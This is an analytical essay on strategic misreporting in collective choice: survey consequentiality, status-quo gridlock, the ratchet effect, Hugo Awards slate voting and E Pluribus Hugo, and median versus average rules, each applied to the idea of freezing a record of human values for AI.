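Most surveys about values would not bind anyone directly, so respondents' incentives depend on what they believe will happen to their answers. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested this with 220 people in Quebec. Each voted yes or no on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars (C$). For three of the four groups, the votes could lead to real planting and real payments. The fourth group paid nothing but knew that policymakers would see the results.

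The researchers used the votes to estimate what people would pay for a typical project, three rows of trees along 600 metres of road. The estimate was C$45.05 in the group with the clearest payment rule and C$59.63 in the survey group, about a third higher. The researchers found no significant difference between the paying groups and the survey participants who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

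That does not prove the gap had disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, Vossler, Doyon and colleagues (2010) dropped the 25 survey participants who expected little or no influence. The estimates became C$46.10 and C$54.50, still C$8.40 apart, and only 30 people remained in the survey group. The researchers also did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who expected to have influence may have differed in other ways. And requiring a "more than weak" chance of influence is stricter than the theory, which requires only a chance above zero.

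Keeping the decision rule secret did not clearly prevent strategic thinking. The researchers told one of the paying groups that its votes would matter, but not how. In that group, 13 of 52 people said that thinking about how others might vote had affected at least one of their votes, compared with 7 of 58 in the group with the clearest rule and 1 of 55 in the survey group. Most of the 13 changed only one or two votes, and some may have been trying to be considerate. Vossler and colleagues warn that strategic answers could be more common on hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched views or distrust policymakers' aims. The values of powerful AI would probably be such a topic.

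People who expect their answers to be ignored can either overstate or understate their support for a proposal. Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, surveyed registered voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, before a 2010 referendum on raising property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and protection of the water supply. In the referendum, 53.5% voted yes. In the survey, 57.4% of respondents who thought their answers might count said yes, but only 25.6% of those who thought their answers would not count did. At the card show, the hypothetical vote had inflated support. An organiser therefore could not correct for disbelief by subtracting a standard amount from the yes share. A freeze might make answers more informative by convincing people that their answers count, provided that they did not think one answer among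 billions was too small to matter.

### Dividing values into yes-or-no questions

A record of human values would need many yes-or-no questions, and asking many may not preserve the incentive to be honest, even if each question would do so alone. Vossler and colleagues prove that honesty is still the best strategy across a series of such questions if at most one of the proposals can take effect, each vote influences only the proposal it names, and each proposal matches one possible policy exactly. A record of values would break the first condition because it would adopt many answers together. Honesty could then remain the best strategy only if a person's view of each item did not depend on whether the others were adopted.

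Suppose people vote separately on two rules for an AI. The disclosure rule would have it volunteer every medical risk to patients, and the asking rule would have it first ask how much they want to know. A voter values having both rules at 10, only the asking rule at 5, neither at 4, and only the disclosure rule at 0. The disclosure rule therefore gains her 5 if the asking rule passes and loses her 4 if it fails. If her vote on disclosure doesn't affect the other result, she should support it only if she thinks the asking rule has more than a 4 in 9 chance of passing. Her vote thus depends on how she expects other people to vote, and no answer to the disclosure question alone expresses what she wants.

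The motive to reject an acceptable offer can also return within a single questionnaire. Carson and Groves note that people who have seen a public good offered at a low price may reasonably refuse it at a higher one, even if it is worth the higher price to them, because they now believe a cheaper version is possible. Similarly, a person shown a strict and a lenient version of a rule for AI might reject the lenient one in the hope of getting the strict one, even if she prefers the lenient one to no rule. Ruling out later votes would not remove that hope, because both versions would be part of the same final vote.

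## Decisions that can be reopened: standing laws and renegotiated contracts

When rejection is final, a voter has no reason to turn down an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. Two other motives for misreporting depend on the chance to revise a decision. People may vote against a policy they want today because they fear they could not get rid of it later. They may also hide the least they would accept, because whoever learns it will offer them less next time. Economists have studied the first motive mainly in legislatures and the second in workplaces. Making a decision permanent could remove both motives, but only if people believe it will stay permanent.

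### Voting to protect a default

Most laws stay in force until somebody changes them. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled how this affects votes when circumstances change. Two players vote between two policies in every period, and their preferences shift between periods. A policy takes effect if both vote for it; otherwise the policy already in force stays. The result becomes the default for the next vote.

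In a 2011 version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper use public spending to illustrate the problem. A fiscal conservative and a liberal may both want the government to spend more during a recession and less during a boom, but they disagree in ordinary years. The conservative may refuse extra spending in a recession because she expects the liberal to block a return to lower spending afterwards, and the liberal may refuse cuts in a boom because he expects her to block a later increase.

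Some invented numbers show how strong this motive can be. Suppose that chance decides afresh each year which kind of year it is.

| Kind of year | Share of years | Conservative prefers | Liberal prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 25% | High spending, by 2 | High spending, by 2 |
| Boom | 25% | Low spending, by 2 | Low spending, by 2 |
| Ordinary | 50% | Low spending, by 1 | High spending, by 1 |

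Let g be the conservative's gain this year from high instead of low spending. Let V(low) and V(high) be what the future is worth to her if next year's default is low or high. With a yearly discount factor δ, she should vote for high spending if

g > δ[V(low) − V(high)].

The right-hand side is her *cutoff*. A player who voted purely on this year's merits would have a cutoff of zero.

Suppose that δ = 0.95, spending is low, a recession begins, and the conservative expects the liberal to vote on the merits every year. If high spending passes, she expects to lose 1 in each ordinary year until the next boom or recession, when the two will agree again and the default will no longer matter. Her cutoff is therefore 0.475 + 0.475² + 0.475³ + … ≈ 0.9. She votes for high spending in this recession, where it is worth 2 to her, but would vote against it in a milder one where it was worth 0.5.

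The liberal has the same reason to refuse cuts in a mild boom. If he refuses them, high spending lasts longer once it starts, so her cutoff rises, and her refusals raise his cutoff in turn. At the extreme, each expects the other never to give up a favourable default. She would then expect high spending to be permanent and to cost her 0.5 a year on average, because her gains in recessions and losses in booms cancel out. Her cutoff becomes (0.95 + 0.95² + …) × 0.5 = 9.5, so she refuses extra spending even in a severe recession. He refuses cuts in booms for the same reason, so spending never changes, although the two agree about it in half of all years. Dziuda and Loeper call this complete gridlock.

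Gridlock requires both players to be patient and to expect obstruction from each other. With less patient players, at δ = 0.7, the extreme cutoff is only about 1.2, so the conservative would accept high spending in a recession even if she thought it would never end. And if both players expect votes on the merits, her cutoff stays below 1 however patient she is.

Players can reach gridlock even if they don't differ much. If ordinary years made up only one year in 50 and δ were 0.995, the extreme cutoff would be 199 × 0.02, or about 4, and gridlock could still persist. The 2016 paper reports that, in general, players with arbitrarily similar preferences can reach gridlock if they are patient enough. In a 2010 version, Dziuda and Loeper give an example in which very patient players end up in complete gridlock even though their preferences agree 64% of the time.

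The direction of each player's bias depends on what that player expects to want when the two disagree, because the default matters only then. If booms became so common that even the liberal preferred low spending on average, he would still want high spending as the default, as long as he expected the conservative to agree with him in booms and recessions. The default would then matter only in ordinary years, when the two disagree. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples from 2011, both players prefer the right-wing policy on average, yet the less right-wing player votes with a bias towards the left. Their preferences conflict 34% of the time, and their votes conflict more than twice as often.

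Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) notes that legislators' voting records may misrepresent their true positions. Anyone who inferred a conservative legislator's values from her votes under gridlock might wrongly conclude that she opposed extra spending even in a severe recession.

### Majority rule and sunset clauses

The bias disappears if the default never decides the outcome. Under simple majority rule with two policies and an odd number of voters, one side always has a majority and gets its way whichever policy is in force, so nobody gains by protecting a default. Dziuda and Loeper prove that votes then follow current preferences if voters differ along a single left–right scale. The distortion therefore comes from combining a persistent default with a rule that requires more than a simple majority to change it.

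The other remedy is to reset the default before each vote. A *sunset clause* does this by making a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. If extra spending lapsed after a year, the conservative could support it in a recession without risking anything later. The United Kingdom's income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it each year. In the United States, many provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 had a four-year sunset clause.

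Dziuda and Loeper find that a well-chosen default, set independently of past votes, usually raises the players' combined welfare, but it may favour one of them. A return to low spending would suit the conservative in every ordinary year, so the liberal might oppose the clause. In the 2010 paper, he refuses to let the extra spending expire if he thinks the conservative wants it badly enough to accept it permanently, and he offers the clause if he thinks she will otherwise vote no.

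### The ratchet effect

In 1931, the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published interviews with American factory workers. One worked at a large tyre plant that paid by the piece. When people in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. The workers then took care to earn no more than $7 a day, although they could have produced much more. This is the *ratchet effect*, in which people conceal what they can do or would accept because revealing it would bring them worse terms later.

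The same could happen when people negotiate an AI's values. Suppose a religious group wants an AI never to joke about its scripture but would settle for a warning before such jokes. If the group admits that it would settle, the designers may offer only the warning at the next revision. The group can avoid this by exaggerating and insisting that it would accept nothing short of a ban.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) tested the effect with students in France. Some played owners of a food stand, and others played highly productive workers who rented it. A computer played the less productive workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. Owners did not know which kind of worker they had. They charged a rent of 15 for the first week, saw whether output was high or low, and then set a rent of 30 or 66 for the next two weeks. Less productive workers could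 not afford the higher rent and refused it.

| Productive worker's first-week output | Earnings in first week | Rent for next two weeks | Earnings in next two weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, which reveals productivity | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low, which conceals it | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

A worker who conceals loses 12.5 at first and gains 36 later, if the owner responds as the table assumes. Owners usually did, setting the higher rent after 92% of high first-week outputs and 12% of low ones.

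Productive workers chose high output 93% of the time when the game had only one round. When a second round followed, they chose it 38% of the time in the first round and 95% in the second. So they concealed their productivity while the owner could still use the information, and stopped once no later round remained. But only 14 people played productive workers in this version, and four of them always revealed their productivity.

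Competition almost eliminated the effect. When each worker could choose between two owners, productive workers always chose high output in the first round. People would have no such choice if there were only one permanent record of human values.

Concealment also depends on whether one person's behaviour affects the later terms. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid students in Texas 20 cents for each envelope they filled in ten minutes. With no threat to their pay, students filled about 35 on average. In one condition, anyone who filled more than 29 would earn only 10 cents per envelope in a second ten-minute period, and students held back considerably. In another, all seven members of a group would have their rate halved if at least four of them exceeded 29, and students showed very little sign of holding back. Each member could work at full speed and hope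 that the others would restrain themselves. But when groups could talk privately for three minutes beforehand, the ratchet effect returned.

By the same reasoning, one person among billions has little to gain by hiding what they would accept, because the organisers would hardly notice a single honest answer. A church, party or union that could coordinate its members' answers would have much more to gain.

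### Commitment and the revelation principle

In the rental game, an owner who could make a binding promise could easily get productive workers to reveal themselves. Suppose she commits at the start to charge 30 in the second round whatever she learns. A productive worker then chooses high output and earns 35 + 70 = 105, compared with 92.5 from concealment. The owner collects 15 + 30 = 45, the same as she would under concealment.

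Commitment is so useful because of a general result called the *revelation principle*. Given any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone, a designer can build a second mechanism that collects people's preferences, computes what each person would have reported in the first, and applies the first mechanism's rule to those reports. If everyone answers honestly, the outcome is the same. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie would only replace the report made on that person's behalf with one they could already have chosen in the first mechanism. A designer looking for the best achievable outcome therefore needs to consider only mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium.

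This is a weaker property than strategyproofness, because honesty may be a person's best choice only if others are honest too. It also does not guarantee a good outcome. If everyone exaggerated in the first mechanism, the second would apply the same exaggeration to their honest answers and produce the same result.

The argument also assumes that the designer sticks to the announced rule after learning the truth. In the rental game, a productive worker who conceals her productivity leaves the owner unsure whether to raise the rent. If she reports it truthfully and the owner sees the report, the owner will want to charge her 66, so she lies because she expects this. The revelation principle in its usual form therefore fails when the designer can't commit in advance to what happens in later rounds.

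Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, recover a version of the revelation principle for a designer who can commit to the rules of the current round but not to those of later ones. A person reports truthfully to a mechanism, which hides the report from the designer and sends a signal that determines what the designer believes about the person. The outcome of the current round depends on the report only through that signal. The designer's planned actions in later rounds must also be what the designer would choose at that point, given that belief. Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome available without long-term commitment. These mechanisms cannot reproduce everything that a designer with full commitment could achieve.

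The rental game shows why it helps to limit what the designer learns. An owner who thinks that a worker is productive with probability p expects 66p from the high rent and 30 from the low one, so she prefers the low rent when p is below 30/66, or about 45%. Since a third of workers are productive, she keeps the rent low if she learns nothing from the signal, but she would be tempted to raise it if the signal pushed her estimate above 45%. The organisers of a survey about AI could similarly use software that withheld individual answers and released only a summary that would not tempt anyone to reopen the terms. This would still depend on a commitment, because people would have to trust that nobody could unlock the answers later. Doval and Skreta study one person facing one designer, so applying their result to a survey of billions is an inference.

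A designer who deals with many people may have another reason to keep promises. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025), a firm gradually learns which of its many workers have low costs. If it breaks its promise to a worker who has revealed low costs, the others see this and stop revealing anything. Fear of losing this information can keep the firm honest, but only while some workers still have something to reveal. A freeze that collected everybody's values on one date would remove this protection, because the organisers would have nothing more to learn. It would need another source of credibility, such as AI systems that nobody could alter.

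### Believed and doubted freezes

If people fully believe in a freeze, both motives disappear. They don't need to protect a default or hide what they would accept, because there will be no later bargaining in which the organisers could use that information to offer worse terms. The organisers must also fix the rule for combining answers before they collect any. Otherwise they could learn what a group would settle for and then choose a rule that gave it no more than that, which would bring back the ratchet effect within a single round.

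People may still vote for something other than what they want today. Suppose that the conservative and the liberal vote during a recession to set one level of spending forever. High spending would benefit the conservative by 2 this year but harm her by 9.5 over all later years, in present terms, so she votes for low spending. She would cast the same vote under gridlock, but there the question is about this year's spending, so she would be misrepresenting her view. Here the question covers all years, and low spending is the permanent policy she prefers. Someone who compared her vote here only with her wishes during the recession would wrongly conclude that she had lied.

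The two could avoid part of this conflict by permanently adopting a rule that depends on circumstances. Both would accept high spending in recessions and low spending in booms, so they would disagree only about ordinary years. Dziuda and Loeper similarly suggest that the defaults in ordinary laws could depend on the state of the economy. A record of values could likewise specify when an AI should favour caution and when speed, but only for circumstances that people had thought of by the recording date.

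If people doubt that a freeze will hold, they still have a reason to conceal things. In the rental game, concealment costs the worker 12.5 and gains her 36 if a second round takes place, so it pays if she thinks the chance of a second round is above 12.5/36, or about 35%. If a freeze did hold, concealment would hurt her more, because the terms based on her false report would last. Suppose she would keep losing 12.5 a week if the terms became permanent, but would gain 18 a week if the owner soon reopened them. Over a long future, concealment then pays if the chance of reopening is above 12.5/(12.5 + 18), or about 41%. So a worker might conceal her productivity even if she thought the freeze would probably hold. People used to AI companies revising their rules every few months might well doubt that a freeze on an AI's values would last.

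### Values that only broad agreement can change

Some people who reject a full freeze might still want an AI's values to be hard to change, and propose that amendments need a supermajority, as many constitutions do, of perhaps two-thirds or nine-tenths of voters. This rule can produce more strategic voting than either a full freeze or simple majority rule, because the recorded values would remain the default, people would keep voting on whether to change them, and a minority could block any change.

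Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 paper gives three reasons why a higher voting threshold makes change less likely. First, the voters whose consent decides the outcome are further apart, so their preferences conflict more often. Second, these voters are more extreme, so they have a stronger bias towards their favoured default. Third, because disagreement is more likely, they have even more reason to protect that default. The first reason would apply even if everyone voted honestly, while the other two come from strategic voting. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), which analyses a similar model of lawmaking, finds that the strategic effect also grows when circumstances are more volatile and when people expect future policymakers to be more polarised. Both conditions seem likely while powerful AI is changing society.

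A rule that protects one policy from repeal can even keep people from adopting it. In an example from the 2011 paper, three voters choose repeatedly between policies L and R. The middle voter prefers L 69% of the time, so under simple majority rule L is in force 69% of the time. A second rule lets a majority adopt R but requires a unanimous vote to repeal it. If everyone voted on current preferences, L would be in force 55% of the time in the long run, so this rule would favour R as intended. With strategic voting, L is in force 99.96% of the time. The middle voter almost never agrees to R, because the most right-wing voter could then block a return to L. Similarly, if an organiser made a new AI safety rule almost impossible to repeal, people who wanted it now might vote against it.

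Announcing a freeze in advance could also cause trouble if it let one side block changes. Suppose the conservative and the liberal know that the policy in force after a vote in five years will become permanent, and that both must agree to change it. The conservative is always better off with permanent low spending and the liberal with permanent high spending, so they will disagree in that final vote whatever kind of year it is, and the policy already in force will last forever. If a recession comes before the deadline, the conservative would lose the full 9.5 by agreeing to high spending, so she refuses. Without the coming freeze, her cutoff would have been only 0.9 if she expected the liberal to vote on the merits, and she would have agreed. If an odd number of people decided by simple majority at the deadline, the policy already in force would have no such advantage, and she could support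 extra spending during the recession.

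## The Hugo Awards: an organised bloc and a change of rules

One voter among billions has almost no chance of changing a result, but an organised group can have a good chance. In 2015, a minority of voters filled most of the places on the final ballot for the Hugo Awards, annual prizes for science fiction and fantasy, by coordinating their votes. The awards' organisers published detailed counts, and members later changed the voting rule.

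### The 2015 slates

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, choose the Hugo winners in two stages. In 2015, each member could nominate up to five works in each category, without ranking them. The five works with the most nominations became finalists, and members then ranked the finalists to choose a winner.

*A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) traces the campaign to 2013, when the novelist Larry Correia urged his readers to register and vote. In 2014 he published a *slate*, a list of works for supporters to nominate, but only a few of them became finalists and none won. In 2015 there were two overlapping slates, Brad Torgersen's Sad Puppies and Theodore Beale's Rabid Puppies.

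The novelette category, for long short stories, was fairly typical. About 29% of voters nominated more slate works than other works, and about 14% nominated only slate works. Sasquan's *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), the official count from that year's Worldcon, lists 1,031 ballots naming 314 different novelettes. The top five, all from the slates, received 165 to 267 nominations each, while the most popular of the rest received 72.

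Slate works initially took all five places in seven of the 17 categories. After withdrawals and eligibility rulings, they held 59 of the 85 places, according to *Re-Entering The Lists* (2015) on the fan news site File 770. A few, such as the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, were popular enough to qualify without a slate.

Other members opposed the slates in the second stage, where they could rank "No Award" above any finalist. No Award won all five categories in which every finalist came from a slate, with 51% to 66% of first choices. *Guardians of the Galaxy* was the only slate finalist to win. Far more people voted in this stage (5,950) than had nominated (2,122). Many had joined too late to nominate, since File 770's *Sasquan Reaches 10,000 Membership Mark* (2015) reports that the convention sold 3,774 supporting memberships between the end of January and mid-July. These cost $40 and carried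 a vote, though some buyers may have supported the slates.

The slates nearly kept the eventual winner of the novelette award off the ballot. The story, which had 72 nominations, got a place only because the organisers disqualified a slate story that had come out a year too early.

### Why scattered votes lose

Suppose 100 people choose two finalists, and each may nominate one or two works. Forty belong to a bloc that backs X and Y, but two of its members forget to list Y. The other 60 have not coordinated.

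| Number of voters | Works nominated |
|---|---|
| 38 | X and Y |
| 2 | X |
| 20 | A |
| 12 | A and C |
| 16 | B |
| 12 | B and C |

X receives 40 nominations, Y 38, A 32, B 28 and C 24. If the two works with the most nominations go through, the bloc takes both places with 40% of the voters.

The bloc's members need not be lying. Forty people who independently loved X and Y would have had the same effect, and no rule that uses only the ballots could distinguish the two groups. But Quinn and Schneier point out that a slate also makes it easy for people to nominate works they have never read. Those nominations are misreports. At the 2015 business meeting, one member proposed requiring nominators to confirm that they knew each work personally. The chair ruled this outside the scope of the motion under discussion, according to minutes published by the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS 2016),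 which governs the awards.

An open-ended survey about an AI's values would have the same weakness. If each person named five principles, honest answers might be spread across thousands of wordings, and a small group that agreed on five exact phrases could top the list.

### E Pluribus Hugo

The replacement rule, called E Pluribus Hugo ("out of many, a Hugo"), leaves the ballot unchanged but changes the count, which now takes place in rounds. In each round, one point per ballot is split equally among the nominees on that ballot that are still in the running. Of the two works with the fewest points, the one that fewer people nominated is eliminated. The rounds continue until the required number of finalists remains.

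| Work | Nominations | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 | Points in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Y | 38 | 19 | 19 | Out |
| A | 32 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| B | 28 | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| C | 24 | 12 | Out | Out |

In round 1, C and Y have the fewest points. C has fewer nominations, so it drops out, and each of its 24 supporters now gives their whole point to A or B. In round 2, X and Y have the fewest points because the bloc is still splitting its support between them. Y has two fewer nominations than X, so it drops out. In round 3, B loses to A, so the finalists are X and A.

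E Pluribus Hugo counts both nominations and points because counting nominations alone rewards slates, and counting points alone rewards voters who list only their favourite. A voter who lists one work instead of five can give it at most an extra four-fifths of a point and no extra nominations.

A bloc could tell some members to leave certain works off their ballots. Quinn and Schneier prove that if nobody outside the bloc shares its tastes, such a plan wins it at most one more finalist than if all its members nominated their joint favourites. The bloc would also need to know very precisely how everyone else was voting. In the example, dividing its votes between X and Y differently would not help. To win both places, the bloc would have to raise X above B's 28 points in round 2. That would leave Y with fewer than 12 points, and so fewer than 24 nominations, and Y would lose to B.

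### Tests on real and simulated ballots

Quinn and Schneier, who helped to develop the rule, applied it to the 2015 ballots. The slates would have lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others, so every category would have had at least one non-slate finalist. But the slates would still have taken four of the five places for novelettes. Only 24% of the other voters had nominated any of the five most popular non-slate novelettes, so most of their ballots had no influence on the later rounds.

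This is weaker protection than the rule's sponsors had promised. In a Q&A in the 2015 minutes, they predicted that slate works would generally eliminate one another until only one was left, and that slates would never get a disproportionate share of the final ballot.

Quinn and Schneier also added invented slate voters to the 2014 ballots, which had much less bloc voting. The table gives the share of all voters that a bloc needed to win most or all of the five places. The looser bloc copied actual slate supporters from 2015, some of whom also nominated other works.

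| Places won | Identical votes, old rule | Identical votes, new rule | Looser bloc, old rule | Looser bloc, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 14% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 39% | 69.5% |

A variant that gives less weight to ballots with several surviving nominees raised the thresholds for identical votes to 35%, 49% and 66%. Members gave it a first approval in 2016, according to an attendee's *WSFS Business Meeting #3 Summary* (2016). However, the rules in force in 2024 still divided each point equally.

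Under E Pluribus Hugo, a large bloc can still win several places on the final ballot, and a smaller one can still get a single work through by concentrating on it. Its sponsors considered this fair, because any large group of fans should be able to put a favourite on the ballot. A critic quoted in File 770's *Hugo Voting Rules Proposals Sponsored By Harris, Buff, Standlee, Others* replied that guaranteeing a couple of broadly acceptable finalists per category was too low a bar. One bad finalist does little harm in the Hugos, because members can rank it below No Award. If every item on a list of values bound an AI permanently, a bloc might need only one place on it to do lasting damage.

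### The cost of organising

Let F be the fixed cost of organising a bloc, and let G be the bloc's expected gain from one year's result. In a yearly contest where the bloc must pay F again each year, organising is worthwhile if G > F. In a frozen contest, it is worthwhile if GD > F, where D is the horizon factor. Suppose 300 people each have to buy a $40 membership, so F is $12,000, and they value a year's success at $2,000 in total. They would not organise for a yearly prize, but they would for a permanent one, which would be worth $40,000 to them if D = 20.

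Some costs of organising, such as building a mailing list, arise only once. A bloc that could reuse its list every year might gain as much in total from a yearly contest as from a frozen one, unless its opponents changed the rules. The Puppies had two years under the old rule. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, two years of success are worth 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 times one year's, or $3,900 in the example. A bloc that expects reform can therefore decide that organising isn't worth the cost, even if it would have organised for a frozen contest.

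A group also has a much better chance of changing the result than one person. In the coin-toss race among eight billion people, a bloc of 90,000 that switched from C to B together would have about a one in three chance. But if A led B by one percentage point, the bloc would need more than 80 million people.

Churches, parties and unions already have members and ways to reach them, so their F is low and they may organise even for a yearly vote. A freeze would also make organising worthwhile for groups that had to start from nothing, including opponents of the first bloc. Many people expected rival slates in the 2016 Hugos, but none appeared, partly because slates had been widely condemned and voters would probably have ranked No Award above the works on them. Such restraint would be harder to sustain if the result were permanent.

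### Promises inside a bloc

A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if, whatever others report, no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Majority voting between two options meets this standard, because when everyone votes honestly, those who would gain from a different winner have already voted for it. Other mechanisms can be strategyproof for individuals but not for groups.

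Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara hold separate majority votes on two rules for an AI, one proposed by Ana and one by Ben. Each rule is worth 5 to its proposer and leaves each of the others worse off by 1. If all three vote honestly, both rules fail by two votes to one, and nobody can gain by being the only one to misreport. But if Ana and Ben agree to support each other's rules, both pass, so Ana and Ben each gain 4 and Cara loses 2.

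If the votes are simultaneous and secret, Ben can gain 5 instead of 4 by breaking his promise, because his own rule passes with Ana's help while hers fails. Ana has the same temptation, and if both break their promises, both rules fail. In a yearly vote, Ana could punish Ben by refusing to deal with him again. A frozen vote removes that threat, which makes this kind of bargain harder to keep.

It does much less to divide people who want the same thing. A slate supporter who liked all five works had no reason to nominate anything else. He might still free-ride, saving his $40 and leaving others to nominate, since one ballot would rarely matter. A bloc can reduce free riding through private discussion and social pressure, much as talking in private restored the ratchet effect in Cardella and Depew's experiment. The Puppies' discipline was loose, since about half of those who mostly nominated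 slate novelettes also nominated others, but this hardly mattered because the remaining votes were so scattered.

Secret ballots prevent a leader from checking who kept a promise. But if the full ballots from a long questionnaire are published, a leader could identify members' ballots by giving each member a different pattern of answers to unimportant questions. The data that Quinn and Schneier received did not link a voter's choices in one category to those in another. A survey of values could similarly separate each person's answers before releasing them, or publish only totals.

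### Repair by repetition

The *Constitution of the World Science Fiction Society* (2024) requires two successive annual meetings to approve any amendment. Members backed the proposed rule, E Pluribus Hugo, by 186 votes to 62 in August 2015, but the old rule still applied to the 2016 awards. That year, 64 of the Rabid Puppies slate's 81 recommendations reached the ballot, according to File 770.

Members ratified the new rule in 2016 and first used it in 2017. File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022) explains that the rule would have lapsed in 2022 unless members renewed it. *2022 WSFS Business Meeting Summary* (Standlee, 2022) reports that they renewed it by 59 votes to 26. By then they had seen six ballots produced under it.

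These reforms protected later awards but came too late for the 2015 one. A work normally competes only in the year after its publication, so the most popular novella outside the slates, with 124 nominations, had missed its chance. A frozen record of values would leave everyone in the same position, because there would be no later vote in which to use a better rule.

The designers of a permanent vote would therefore have to anticipate attacks that nobody had yet tried. Schneier warned in *On voting systems* (2015), written soon after the slates succeeded, that this is much harder than fixing a known abuse. An honest trial run would not be enough to show that a rule was safe. The writer Jo Walton, who researched the history of the Hugos, told Quinn and Schneier that she had found no slates, or even allegations of slates, between 1953 and 2014, although the old rule was vulnerable to them. Before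 a permanent vote, organisers could instead pay rival teams to try to capture a trial vote, then fix any weaknesses this exposed.

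## Averages, medians and AI training on human comparisons

Hugo voters chose among separate works, but many questions about an AI's values are about degree. Suppose five people decide how frank an AI should be about medical risks, on a scale from 0 (say nothing) to 10 (say everything). Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10. People have a reason to exaggerate if the organisers adopt the average of the five reports, but not if they adopt the median, which is the middle report when all five are sorted.

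### Exaggeration under an average

If everyone is honest, the average is 5.6. The person whose ideal is 7 can raise it to 6.2 by reporting 10. The person at 4 can then lower it to 5.4 by reporting 0, and if the person at 2 also reports 0, the average falls to 5. That is the ideal of the person at 5, so he stays honest. The reports are now 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

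*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) proves that average voting has only one equilibrium result. Everyone whose ideal is above that result reports the top of the scale, and everyone whose ideal is below it reports the bottom. Only people who want exactly that result may report something in between. Someone reading these five reports later would see four extreme answers, although only one of the five people wanted an extreme setting.

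The lone supporter of C in the nine-voter example had to guess whether she would be pivotal. Under an average, every report moves the result, so a person only needs to know which side of her ideal it will fall on. But in a large group, her report moves it very little. Suppose that the person at 7 loses 1 unit of utility a year for each point between her ideal and the actual setting. In a group of n people, reporting 10 gains her 3/n a year. If a false answer lowers her utility by 0.1, as in the earlier example, she benefits from exaggerating in groups of fewer than 30 when the result lasts a year. With a horizon factor of D = 20, she benefits in groups of fewer than 600. Permanence therefore multiplies the critical group size by D, compared with D² in the coin-toss race.

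Organisers might try to prevent exaggeration by discarding extreme reports. Some sports use the *Olympic mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Honest reports from the five people would then give (4 + 5 + 7)/3, or about 5.3. If the person at 7 reports 10, the organisers drop only one of the two tens, and the result rises to (4 + 5 + 10)/3, or about 6.3. Her exaggeration raises the result by one point, compared with 0.6 under the plain average.

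### Why nobody gains under a median

The median of the five honest reports is 5. The person at 7 would like a higher setting, but any report of 5 or more leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 would lower it. Similarly, the people at 2 and 4 would like a lower setting, but they can only leave the median at 5 or raise it.

The same argument works for any odd number of people. Let m be the median when one person reports her ideal and everyone else's reports are fixed. If m is her ideal, she can't do better. If m is below her ideal, any other report of m or more leaves the median unchanged, and a report below m can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If m is above her ideal, the same reasoning applies in reverse. The median is therefore strategyproof, so there is no gain from misreporting for a freeze to multiply.

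| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if the person at 7 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Olympic mean | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

The proof requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal setting and, of any two settings on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. A person may still mind excessive frankness more than excessive caution. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because it assumes that people may hold any ranking. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their ideal points. He showed that the median, with or without some fixed ballots added to the real ones, is the only kind of strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and never picks a result that everyone would want to change.

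Some views about AI are not single-peaked. Suppose the person whose ideal is 10 thinks that half-frankness is the worst policy, because it alarms patients without informing them. She might then prefer a median of 4 to one of 5. She could get 4 by reporting 0, which would make the reports 0, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Another person might think that an AI should either always obey its owner or always use its own judgement, and that any mixture is dangerous.

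### Blocs, minorities and strength of feeling

People who want more frankness cannot raise the median above 5 by agreeing to report 10, because their honest answers are already above 5. They would need help from somebody whose ideal is 5 or lower, and that person would end up worse off. The median is therefore group strategyproof on a single scale.

Newcomers can still move the median. Suppose 1,000 people take part, their median and average are both 5, and 400 of them want 6 or more. If just over 200 recruits join and report 10, at least half of the reports are then 6 or higher, so the median rises to 6 or a little more. The same recruits would raise the average to about 5.8. So using a median would not protect against a campaign like the one that brought new voters to the Hugo Awards. A bloc that supplied more than half of all reports could set the median to any value it chose.

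A majority has the same power without organising. If 51 people want a setting of 0 and 49 want 10, the median is 0, and the 49 have no influence. The average is 4.9, even if everyone exaggerates as much as possible. Renault and Trannoy find averages attractive for this reason, and give the example of a community that divides public money between Arabic and Hebrew schools. The argument is stronger when the result is permanent, because a minority that the median ignored could not change the result by later becoming the majority.

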